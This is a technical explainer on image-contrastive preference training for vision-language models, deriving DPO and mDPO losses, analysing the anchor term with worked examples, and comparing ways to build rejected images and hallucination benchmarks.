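# Image-contrastive preference training for vision-language models: one answer, two images

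## Why preference training can leave the image unused

Image-contrastive preference training is a way to fine-tune vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. Ordinary preference training uses two answers to one question about one image, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Image-contrastive training adds a comparison in which the answer stays fixed and the image changes. Developers use preference training largely to stop models from describing things that are not in the image. The new comparison was added because, in one test reported in 2024, preference training worked about as well with the images removed from the training data.

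### How a model scores an answer

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, used a typical design, that of the open model LLaVA. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, a small projection layer maps these into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model processes them together with the question. It then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for every possible next token. The log-probability of a whole answer $y$, given an image $m$ and a question $x$, is the sum over its tokens:

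$$\log \pi(y \mid m, x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid m, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. Every term of the sum is conditioned on the image, but also on the question and the words so far, which are often enough to predict the next word. After "a plate with a knife and a", the word "fork" is likely whatever the picture shows.

That is one way a model comes to hallucinate. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a hallucination as content that seems plausible but is unfaithful to the image. Sun and colleagues count false attributes, relations and surroundings as well as invented objects. One of their examples pairs a photograph of a parked motorcycle that nobody is riding with a question about the rider's gender. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman.

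A preference pair is two answers to the same image and question, with a label marking the better one. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 such labels for about $3,000. They sampled answers from their own model and had crowdworkers pick the one in each pair with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if both hallucinated equally.

### From a preference pair to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on such pairs directly. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

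$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Since only the difference counts, one can add to the reward any amount that depends on the prompt alone without changing a single preference.

The usual procedure before DPO was to fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then search, by reinforcement learning, for the language model $\pi$ that maximizes

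$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

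$Z$ is the partition function, the normalizing sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer, so even an estimate of it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues found a way not to need one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For a vision-language model the prompt becomes an image together with a question, and $Z(x)$ becomes $Z(m,x)$. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, write out this version and note that $Z$ depends on nothing else. The answer does not enter it. The difference between the rewards of the two answers is therefore

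$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m,x)} + \beta \log Z(m,x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m,x)} - \beta \log Z(m,x)$$

and the two $Z$ terms cancel. (They cancel because both answers share one image and one question; with a different image on each side they would not.)

What is left requires only the probabilities of two answers under two models. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training. Its implicit reward for an answer is

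$$\hat r_\theta(m,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,x)}$$

and the loss, averaged over all pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m,x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m,x,y_l)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, which training increases. We call this loss "text DPO" because only the answer text differs between its two sides.

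At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose, for example, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 5 and lowers that of the wrong answer by 15. The margin is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. The pair also influences the model less. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each pair's weight is $\sigma$ of minus its margin, so this pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.12.

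### A margin that needs no image

The image $m$ stands on both sides of the margin, and this is where the trouble starts. Feng and colleagues split the model's preference for the correct answer into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,x)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{image part}}$$

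The text part is the model's preference given the question alone, and the image part is whatever the image adds to that preference. The reference model's probabilities are constant, so any increase in the margin during training must come from these two parts, and the loss is the same whichever part it comes from.

If the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be longer than the preferred ones, or to end with a list of background objects, making that style less probable widens the text part of the margin on many pairs. The annotators had to look at the images to choose between the answers, but a model can reproduce many of their choices from the wording. Since a pair's weight falls as its margin grows, the model then learns little about the image from pairs it has already separated by wording.

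The split is an identity that holds for any model, so it cannot show which part a real training run will widen. Finding that out takes an experiment, and the best-known one used MMHalBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues. The benchmark has 96 open-ended questions about images. A text-only GPT-4 marks each answer from 0 to 6 against a list of the objects in the image and a human reference answer. The MMHalBench score is the mean mark, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers marked below 3 (*ReWEIGH the Evidence*, 2026).

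In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran text DPO on Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, using 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset. They did this twice, once with the images and once with every image removed. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHalBench as the one trained with them, or even slightly better. They call this failure "unconditional preference" because the model learns which answers to prefer without conditioning on the image.

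This experiment tested only one small model on one benchmark, and text DPO with the images improved the model very little. Bunny's score rose from 2.11 to 2.28, and its hallucination rate fell from 0.58 to 0.56, a difference of about two questions out of 96. Matching so small a gain is not hard. Still, the images in the preference data contributed nothing that this test could detect, which is a problem for a method meant to tie answers to images. The result does not show that the trained model ignores images when it answers.

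Other evidence points the same way, though none of it is quite the same experiment. Sun and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, found that standard training on preferences raised their 7B model's score on a general helpfulness benchmark and left its MMHalBench score at 1.8. They put this down to the model earning reward with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal representations of 200 samples, made up of original images and copies with the key content masked out. The two groups largely overlapped, in the base model and also after DPO. DPO did not create this overlap, then, but it did not remove it either. (Overlapping representations need not mean equal answer probabilities, so this is suggestive at most.)

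Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Blindness in DPO* that DPO scores each pair under one fixed input, so nothing in the loss rewards a larger margin when the input contains more information. They measured how much the margin grew when they added a caption to the input, and the growth was close to zero for DPO and two of its variants. However, the model had the image both with and without the caption. A caption that repeats what the image shows might add little even for a model that uses images well, so this result is only indirect evidence about image use.

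### What the benchmarks count

MMHalBench is small, and its judge never receives the image. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments on hallucination in 94% of cases, but *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) checked wins and losses from its own experiments by hand and disagreed with about 20% of the marks. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well. Papers use different judges (*ReWEIGH the Evidence* used GPT-4.1 mini), so their scores are hard to compare.

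Object HalBench checks the objects mentioned in detailed image descriptions against annotations. Its two CHAIR rates come from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is the share of responses with at least one such object. The most common version now comes from *RLHF-V* (2023), which added eight differently worded prompts to make the results more stable.

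AMBER, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, has 1,004 annotated images and needs no language model as a judge. For descriptions it reports four figures:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image;
- object coverage, the share of the annotated objects that the description mentions;
- the hallucination rate, the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object;
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as absent but easy to imagine.

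A separate set of yes/no questions yields accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

The CHAIR figures of AMBER and Object HalBench are not comparable. As *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, AMBER computes the rate for each image and averages the results, whereas Object HalBench pools the objects from all images. For example, if one description has two objects, one of them invented, and another has eight objects, all real, AMBER's method gives 25% and pooling gives 10%.

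Of the four benchmarks, HallusionBench comes closest to testing whether the image affects the answer. *HallusionBench* (2023) describes 1,129 questions on 346 figures, arranged in control pairs. The questions are yes-or-no, and according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), some of the pairs set a true version against a falsified one. A model that answers from the question alone will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong.

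With the other three, a lower hallucination rate may only mean that the model makes fewer claims. In the AMBER results reported in *MDPO* (Wang and colleagues), untrained Bunny covered 75.6% of the annotated objects and hallucinated in 64.9% of its descriptions, while LLaVA-v1.5-7B covered 51.8% and hallucinated in 34.7%. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among six methods that reduce hallucination while the model is answering, with a correlation of 0.70 between AMBER hallucination rate and coverage. The paper did not test preference training, but the same concern applies, because text DPO can teach a model to prefer short, cautious wording without using the image. Every hallucination rate should therefore be reported together with coverage.

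As a remedy, Wang and colleagues proposed in *MDPO* adding a second comparison to the loss, which keeps the correct answer fixed and makes it more probable under the true image than under an altered one.

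## The basic loss with one answer and two images

mDPO keeps text DPO and adds two terms to it, this image-contrast term and an anchor. The anchor counteracts a side effect of preference training, in which the correct answer itself becomes less probable. Wang and colleagues add all three with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$$

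### The three terms

A training example consists of a question $x$, a correct answer $y_w$, a wrong answer $y_l$, the true image $m_w$, and a rejected image $m_l$. In mDPO, the rejected image is a random crop of the true one. Text DPO is unchanged and uses only the true image.

The image-contrast term drops the wrong answer and has the correct one on both sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_w,x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m_l,x,y_w)\big)$$

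The same formula goes by several names. Wang and colleagues' own is conditional preference optimization. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, call it vision-oriented preference learning, and in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) it appears as visual preference DPO. (The partition functions of the two images do not cancel here. The formula simply leaves them out.)

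The anchor involves only the correct answer under the true image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_w,x,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

mDPO sets $\delta$ to zero. The anchor loss is then $\log 2$ when the trained model gives the correct answer the same probability as the reference model does. It rises if the answer becomes less probable and falls if the answer becomes more probable. Wang and colleagues write that the anchor forces the reward to be positive, which is a little too strong. It is a penalty, so the other terms can outweigh it, and it goes on pushing the probability up, ever more weakly, after the reward has passed zero.

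Together, the terms use the probability of the correct answer under both images and the probability of the wrong answer under the true image, but not the probability of the wrong answer under the rejected image. The image-contrast term can therefore be equally low for a model that has learned that a crop no longer supports this particular answer and for one that has learned to make every answer less probable when an image looks cropped.

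### The margin as the widening of a gap

Writing out the two implicit rewards in the image-contrast term and regrouping them gives a form that is easier to interpret:

$$M = \beta\Big(\underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,x)}}_{\text{trained model's gap}} - \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,x)}}_{\text{reference model's gap}}\Big)$$

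The gap is the log-probability of the answer given the true image minus its log-probability given the rejected image. The margin $M$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has widened this gap.

The model cannot widen the gap between the answer's log-probabilities under the two images by getting better at predicting the answer from the text alone. The gap is a sum over tokens, and a word that is equally predictable under both images adds nothing to it. The text part from the previous section, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, is in both log-probabilities, so it cancels. In text DPO it does not cancel, because the two answers have different text parts. *OViP* (2025) shows the cancellation explicitly by splitting the gap into two differences, one between each image's log-probability and the no-image log-probability, and weighting them separately. With equal weights, the no-image term cancels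 and mDPO's term remains.

At the start of training, the two models are identical and have the same gaps, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693 for every example, however different the images are. Suppose the reference model's gap is 30 when the rejected image is solid black and 0.5 when it is a lightly edited copy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model must widen each gap by 10 to reach a margin of 1, from 30 to 40 for the black image and from 0.5 to 10.5 for the edited copy. If the loss used only the trained model's gap, it would start at 0.049 for the black image and 0.668 for the edited copy, and nearly all the training signal would come from the edited copy. Subtracting the reference gap removes this initial bias toward difficult images.

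It also means that the loss depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference model toward favoring the true image. Suppose the reference model finds the correct answer more probable under the rejected image, with a log-probability gap of −2. Moving the gap to −1 lowers the loss, even though the answer is still more probable under the rejected image. The term therefore does less than people often say, which is that it makes the answer more probable under the true image than under the rejected one.

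Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, train on a similar gap, which they call the Perceptual Confidence Gain. They compare an image supplemented with a close-up of its key region against a copy with that region partly erased. They relate the gap's size to the mutual information between the answer and the image features, which measures how much the answer depends on the image. Unlike mDPO's formula, theirs subtracts the reference model's gap for the *wrong* answer, so the margin does not generally start at zero. When they removed this loss from their method, accuracy on HallusionBench fell from 55.6% to 53.4% and the MMHalBench score fell from 2.43 to 2.33. This is modest support for training on the gap, and it comes from a method with several other parts.

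### A worked example

Let $\beta$ be 0.1, as in mDPO. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer a log-probability of −40 under the true image and −42 under the rejected one, so the reference gap is 2. The table shows the starting point and three possible results of training.

| State of the model | True image | Rejected image | Margin | Image-contrast loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
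| Start of training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Correct answer more probable, gap wider | −38 | −50 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.598 |
| Correct answer less probable, gap wider | −44 | −54 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.913 |
| Correct answer more probable under both images | −35 | −37 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.474 |

If training moves the two values to −38 and −50, the gap grows from 2 to 12. The margin is 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1.0 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.313. This is the intended result, with the correct answer about seven times as probable under the true image as it was before training.

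If training moves the two log-probabilities to −44 and −54, the gap still grows, to 10, and the margin is 0.8. The image-contrast loss is 0.371, hardly worse than before. The model has learned to make its answer depend more on the image, but the correct answer is now about 55 times less probable given the true image than it was at the start.

The anchor distinguishes these two cases. The implicit reward of the correct answer under the true image is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when its log-probability rises to −38, and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 when it falls to −44. The anchor losses are 0.598 and 0.913. They differ by 0.315, while the image-contrast losses differ by only 0.058.

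In the last row of the table, the answer has become more probable by the same amount under both images, as it would if the model had memorized the sentence. The anchor loss falls to 0.474, the lowest in the table, but the image-contrast loss does not change. An anchor without an image contrast can thus reward text-only learning, just as text DPO can. Of the four results, the intended one has the lowest sum of the two losses, at 0.911.

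### Why the correct answer loses probability

The bad case in the example is plausible. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the loss in text DPO depends only on the relative change of the two answers, so it falls whether the preferred answer gains more than the other or loses less. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) reports that preferred answers did become less probable and finds that this hurt performance on later tests.

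This may seem odd, since the image-contrast term contains a direct push in the right direction. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the correct answer's log-probability under the true and the rejected image. (The reference model affects only the weight $\sigma(-M)$, never the direction.) One small step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights towards $g_w$ and away from $g_l$. To a first approximation, the answer's log-probability under the true image changes in proportion to

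$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

and the gap changes in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. So the gap widens in any case. The correct answer, however, becomes less probable whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$.

That can happen when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and $g_l$ is longer. The directions should be close because the same weights process the same words with two similar images, and $g_l$ is plausibly longer because the gradient of a word's log-probability tends to be larger when the word is less probable, as it usually is under the crop. Lowering the answer's probability under the crop then also lowers it under the full image. The anchor adds a step along $g_w$ alone, which always raises the answer's probability under the full image.

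The formula also suggests that the anchor is more necessary when the rejected image is very close to the true one, though these papers did not measure this.

### What each term contributed in mDPO

In a 2024 ablation, Wang and colleagues removed the two added terms, separately and together, to find out what each contributes. They again used Bunny-v1.0-3B. The MMHalBench score was 2.28 with text DPO alone, 2.36 with text DPO and the anchor, 2.50 with text DPO and the image-contrast term, and 2.96 with all three.

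The anchor alone thus added 0.08 and the image contrast alone 0.22, while the two together added 0.68, more than twice the sum of 0.30. The worked example suggests that this is because each term blocks a shortcut the other allows. Without the anchor, the model can widen the gap while making its correct answers less probable, and without the image contrast, it can satisfy the anchor using only the text. If this explanation is right, testing the terms one at a time understates what each contributes.

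If the marks on the 96 questions have a standard deviation of about 2, a reasonable guess on a scale from 0 to 6, each mean score has a standard error of about 0.2. The separate gains of 0.08 and 0.22 are then too small to read much into, though the joint gain of 0.68 is harder to attribute to chance. The claim that the terms strengthen each other rests on the joint gain exceeding the sum of the separate gains by 0.38. This excess depends on all four scores, so its standard error would be about 0.4 if their errors were independent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because all four models answered the same questions, but this ablation on its own is still weak evidence that the terms reinforce each other.

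Wang and colleagues also tried extra anchors on the rejected side, one for the wrong answer and one for the rejected image. These gave no clear benefit, with scores of 2.98 and 2.85 against 2.96 for the single anchor. This makes sense because text DPO and the image-contrast term already push down the probabilities on the rejected side, but they don't provide a fixed point for the correct answer.

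### The same terms in later ablations

The closest repetition is in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, which tested all four combinations on AMBER's description task, using LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its method, OPA-DPO, differs from mDPO in several ways. It first fine-tunes the model, with supervision, on correct answers and on the model's own answers as revised by GPT-4V. The rejected image is the true one with 30% of its pixels masked, and the image-contrast term has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the anchor.

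| Terms added to the text loss | Hallucination rate, 7B / 13B (%) | Object coverage, 7B / 13B (%) | Runaway repetition, 7B / 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 / 16.7 | 50.4 / 52.9 | 15.1 / 15.9 |
| Anchor only | 15.4 / 16.9 | 50.7 / 53.1 | 15.7 / 17.1 |
| Image contrast only | 13.2 / 13.5 | 45.6 / 48.5 | 6.7 / 4.6 |
| Both | 11.6 / 12.8 | 47.9 / 48.3 | 0.6 / 0.8 |

The image contrast accounted for most of the reduction in hallucination rate at both model sizes, while the anchor alone had almost no effect. Together they again reduced the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects, but the excess was only 0.8 percentage points at 7B and 0.9 at 13B, which is eight or nine descriptions out of 1,004. The excess on Bunny was much larger.

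The hallucination rate fell partly because the models mentioned fewer objects overall, including real ones. With the image contrast alone, the 7B model mentioned 45.6% of the annotated objects, down from 50.4% with neither term. Adding the anchor recovered about half of the lost coverage at 7B and none of it at 13B. A drop of four or five points in coverage does not cancel out the lower hallucination rate.

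The two terms interact most clearly in their effect on repetition. In about 15% of the descriptions, the models trained with neither term repeated a phrase or sentence without ever producing the token that ends the answer. The anchor alone did not help, and the image contrast alone reduced the rate to 6.7% at 7B. Both together reduced it to below 1%. On Object HalBench, the 7B model invented an object in 13.0% of responses whether it was trained with neither term or both, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 9.6% with neither to 4.3% with both. A model that repeats the same invented object within a response could produce this pattern, so some of the measured gain may come from less repetition more than from less hallucination.

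Two other papers tested their own methods without the anchor. Liu and colleagues also contrast images, but they give each image its own correct answer and its own anchor. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, dropping the anchors raised the MMHalBench hallucination rate from 42.7% to 59.4%, or 16 more questions out of 96, and lowered the score from 2.89 to 2.39. The effect on AMBER's yes/no questions was far smaller (F1 fell from 87.7 to 87.4), and the model without anchors did slightly better on MMStar, a test of general visual ability (36.2 against 34.8). *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025), whose method trains on answers the model revises after a hint, also found consistently worse results without an anchor at both 7B and 13B.

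The most recent ablation is on audio. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) uses mDPO's three terms unchanged but replaces the images with sound recordings, with silence as the rejected input. The model, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, answered multiple-choice questions about the recordings. Validation accuracy rose from 56.0% before training to 71.4% with the full loss. It was 70.4% without text DPO, 68.9% without the contrast term, and 64.0% without the anchor.

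The anchor mattered most here, likely because each answer was a single letter, and raising the probability of the correct letter is close to ordinary supervised training on the right answers. That can teach a model a good deal about a particular set of questions, whether or not the model makes more use of the audio. Cosgrove and colleagues ran no comparison with plain supervised training, so their gain of 15 points does not measure the value of the contrast. The 2.5 points lost without the contrast term are a better estimate of that value. The choice of $\beta$ made a larger difference, with accuracy ranging from 64.4% at 0.05 to 71.4% at 0.20. On the separate test set, the full loss with silence as the rejected input reached 66.7%.

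## How to make the rejected image

Whoever makes the images is responsible for ensuring that the answer is false for the rejected image and that the two images differ only in what the answer describes, because neither can be checked through the image-contrast term.

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a sofa, the question is "What is on the sofa?" and the correct answer is "A brown dog is lying on the sofa." The ideal rejected image shows the same sofa in the same light, with a cat instead of the dog. If the change is so weak that the dog is still visible, the answer is still true, and training penalizes a correct answer. If the change is much larger, the model can distinguish the images without learning anything about dogs.

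The loss formula shows why large changes to the image are a problem. In the earlier example with a black image, the model can widen the gap by 10 if it lowers the log-probability of each of the answer's eight words by 1.25 whenever the image is black. When the rejected image has a cat in place of the dog, the other seven words fit both images equally well, so most of the 10 has to come from the word "dog". A rejected image this close to the true one is called a hard negative.

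### Black images, random images, crops and noise

A black image takes one line of code to make. It can teach the model that the answer should depend on having a picture at all, which helps if the model has been answering from the question alone. But every training example then has the same rejected image, so the model can learn to make any answer less probable when the image is black, and this one rule widens the gap between the answer's probabilities with the two images in every example. Cosgrove and colleagues used silent recordings, which are the audio equivalent.

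A random image is another picture from the dataset, such as a street with a bus. The model now has to match the answer to the kind of scene, but it can do that from the word "sofa" alone, so the animal on the sofa hardly matters. When answers are short, a random image can also fail because the answer is true of it too. For example, "Yes" is the right answer to "Is there an animal in the picture?" for many other photographs.

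For a crop, the program cuts out a random rectangle and enlarges it to the original size. The crop keeps the colors, lighting and camera of the true image, so it is a closer comparison than a random photograph, but it may also keep the dog. If the dog fills the middle third of the picture in both directions, a crop with half the width and half the height always shows at least a quarter of the dog, and shows 69% on average. A crop with a tenth of the original area shows 21% of the dog on average. If the dog is in a corner, the half-size crop misses it completely five times out of nine. Long descriptions are safer than short answers because almost any crop removes something they mention.

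Mirroring the image takes just as little compute and gives a hard negative for answers that depend on left and right. "The dog is to the left of the lamp" becomes false in the mirror image, and little else changes except any lettering. Most answers, such as "A brown dog is lying on the sofa", stay true when the image is mirrored, so mirroring is useless for them.

The effect of adding noise depends on the amount. Light noise leaves the dog plainly visible and the answer still true, while heavy noise gives the model little more information than a black image and lets it recognize the rejected image by its grain. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to the true image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise is stronger than most of the contrast in an ordinary photograph, though large shapes can remain recognizable.

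Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, object to using cropped or noisy images because they have no definite relation to the answer, so a model can learn to reject whatever looks unrealistic without examining the details. This is plausible, but their evidence is benchmark scores for whole training methods, which do not show what the model used to tell the images apart.

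### Neighbors, synthetic images and edits

The remaining methods produce a rejected image that is a complete picture in its own right. The one that needs the least computation is to search the dataset for the most similar image. Liu and colleagues used the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, to turn each training image into a vector. They then paired each image with its nearest neighbor by cosine similarity. This takes one encoder pass per image and no image generation.

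The nearest neighbor of a dog on a sofa may be a cat on a sofa, which would be excellent. It may equally be another brown dog on another sofa. In one pair from Liu and colleagues, the question is how the people in the picture know each other. The first image shows two men and a woman at a dining table, and the second shows two men, a woman and a child at a meal. The correct answers differ in their details, but for both images they come down to relatives or friends sharing a meal. Their own training method writes a separate correct answer for the neighbor, which softens the problem. mDPO's image-contrast term has no such answer, so a developer who uses it with neighbors should first ask a vision-language model whether the answer also holds for the neighbor, and drop the pair if it does. (A larger dataset gives closer neighbors, but it also makes this failure more common.)

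In text-to-image synthesis, an image generator draws the rejected image from a caption. The developer can change "dog" to "cat" in the caption so that the answer is false for the new image. Liu and colleagues instead left the caption unchanged in their tests. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption the true image and gave that caption to the generator FLUX.1-dev. If the caption describes a brown dog on a sofa, a generator that follows it draws another brown dog on a sofa, and the two images differ only in what the caption left out or got wrong.

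Generating the rejected image from an altered caption still changes too much. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* points out that no caption lists every detail of a scene, so the generator produces a different sofa, room and lighting along with the cat. Generated images may also have a recognizable style. The model can then separate true from rejected images by their general look.

Local editing avoids most of this by changing only part of the true image. In inpainting, the developer marks the region with the dog and a generator fills it with a cat. Newer editing models take the image and a written instruction instead. When the edit works, the result is close to ideal, but an editor can also leave the dog unchanged, alter the cushions too, or leave traces around the edited region. Wu and colleagues worry about such traces even in carefully edited pairs, so their loss uses each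 image in a pair as the true one once.

### Two tests that seem to disagree about crops

Wang and colleagues trained mDPO with four kinds of rejected image and measured response-level CHAIR.

| Rejected image | Responses with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|
| Random other image | 40.7 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7 |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 32.3 |
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0 |

MoCo v2, a method for training image encoders without labels, augments images with random crops, color changes, blurring and mirroring that are meant to leave the content recognizable. This CHAIR figure usually comes from Object HalBench, which has 300 descriptions, so each rate would have a standard error of nearly 3 points. With an error that size, random images are clearly worse than the best crop, but the differences of 5 to 7 points between the best crop and the other two could be chance.

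The paper doesn't make clear what "0–20%" refers to. Cropping less than 20% could mean removing less than a fifth of the picture or keeping less than a fifth. Wang and colleagues describe the rejected image as having insufficient visual information, which favors the second reading, because a photograph that loses a tenth of its area at the edges loses very little information. The convention in PyTorch's image library also favors it, since the range given to the random-crop function is the share of the area to keep, but neither point is conclusive.

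The two readings lead to opposite advice. If the percentage is the part kept, small crops did better than large ones, presumably because the dog is usually missing from them. Random images did worst even though the answer is false for nearly all of them, presumably because they are too easy to tell apart from the true image. If the percentage is the part removed, the crops closest to the original did best even though the answer was still true for most of them. That would be a strange result for a term meant to penalize answers that do not fit the image, so the first reading seems more likely. Anyone reusing the recipe should still set the kept share explicitly and look at some crops before training.

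Liu and colleagues compared five kinds of rejected image on LLaVA-1.5-7B: black images, crops with half the width and height, noise, synthetic images and CLIP neighbors. They tested each kind with mDPO and with their own method, SymMPO. CLIP neighbors, noise and synthetic images did better than black images and crops, but the paper gives these results only in a chart, without exact figures.

The results contradict each other less than they seem to, because crops are the only kind of image both tests included, and the crops differed. A crop with half the width and half the height keeps 25% of the area. If Wang and colleagues' percentages refer to the part kept, this crop falls in their weaker range, 20–50%. If they refer to the part removed, it removes 75%, far more than any crop they tried. The winning crop in their test beat random images and MoCo v2 augmentation, neither of which Liu and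 colleagues tested. A small crop might beat a CLIP neighbor or lose to it.

The best choice of rejected image also depends on the loss. SymMPO requires a correct answer for the rejected image, which it also uses as the wrong answer for the true image. A black image has no useful correct answer, and a crop may lack what the question asks about. mDPO requires no answer for the rejected image, and SymMPO beat it with every kind of rejected image tested except black ones. The ranking that Liu and colleagues found therefore partly reflects SymMPO's requirements, and that part may not carry over to the basic loss.

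Liu and colleagues' result for noise fits poorly with Wu and colleagues' objection, because noise was in the better group even though it is at least as easy to spot as cropping. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* cites this comparison as evidence that crops and noise both give poor gains, but Liu and colleagues did not conclude this about noise. They suggest that noise, like neighbors and synthetic images, preserves more of the original's meaning than a half-size crop does. If so, the rejected image should still show a meaningful scene, and an easily spotted alteration does less harm than the shortcut argument implies.

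### MVC: filtering pairs that already exist

A developer can also use existing collections of image pairs that differ in a known detail. CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref together contain 128,419 such pairs. The second image may have a different object, a changed attribute such as color or size, a different number of objects, or the same objects in swapped positions. Image generators and editors produced all the altered versions except the position changes, and the quality varies.

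The dog and cat example comes from this kind of data. Wu and colleagues gave a vision-language model a caption about a dog and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Perplexity was highest with the photograph of the dog, lower with the cat, and lowest with no image, although it should be lowest with the dog. The averages over 1,000 random pairs from CounterCurate had the same order. Many pairs of this kind therefore start training with a negative gap, and the loss does not require the model to reverse it.

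Wu and colleagues built their own dataset, MVC (for Minimal Visual Contrasts), by filtering these collections with two image encoders. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, captures a picture's overall subject. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, captures more of the visual detail. They kept only pairs with SigLIP similarity above 0.7 and DINOv2 similarity below 0.5. This filter removes a pair if the editor failed to replace the dog, because the two images are nearly identical and their DINOv2 similarity is high. It is also likely to remove a pair if the generator drew a cat in a snowfield instead of on a sofa, because the change of scene lowers SigLIP similarity.

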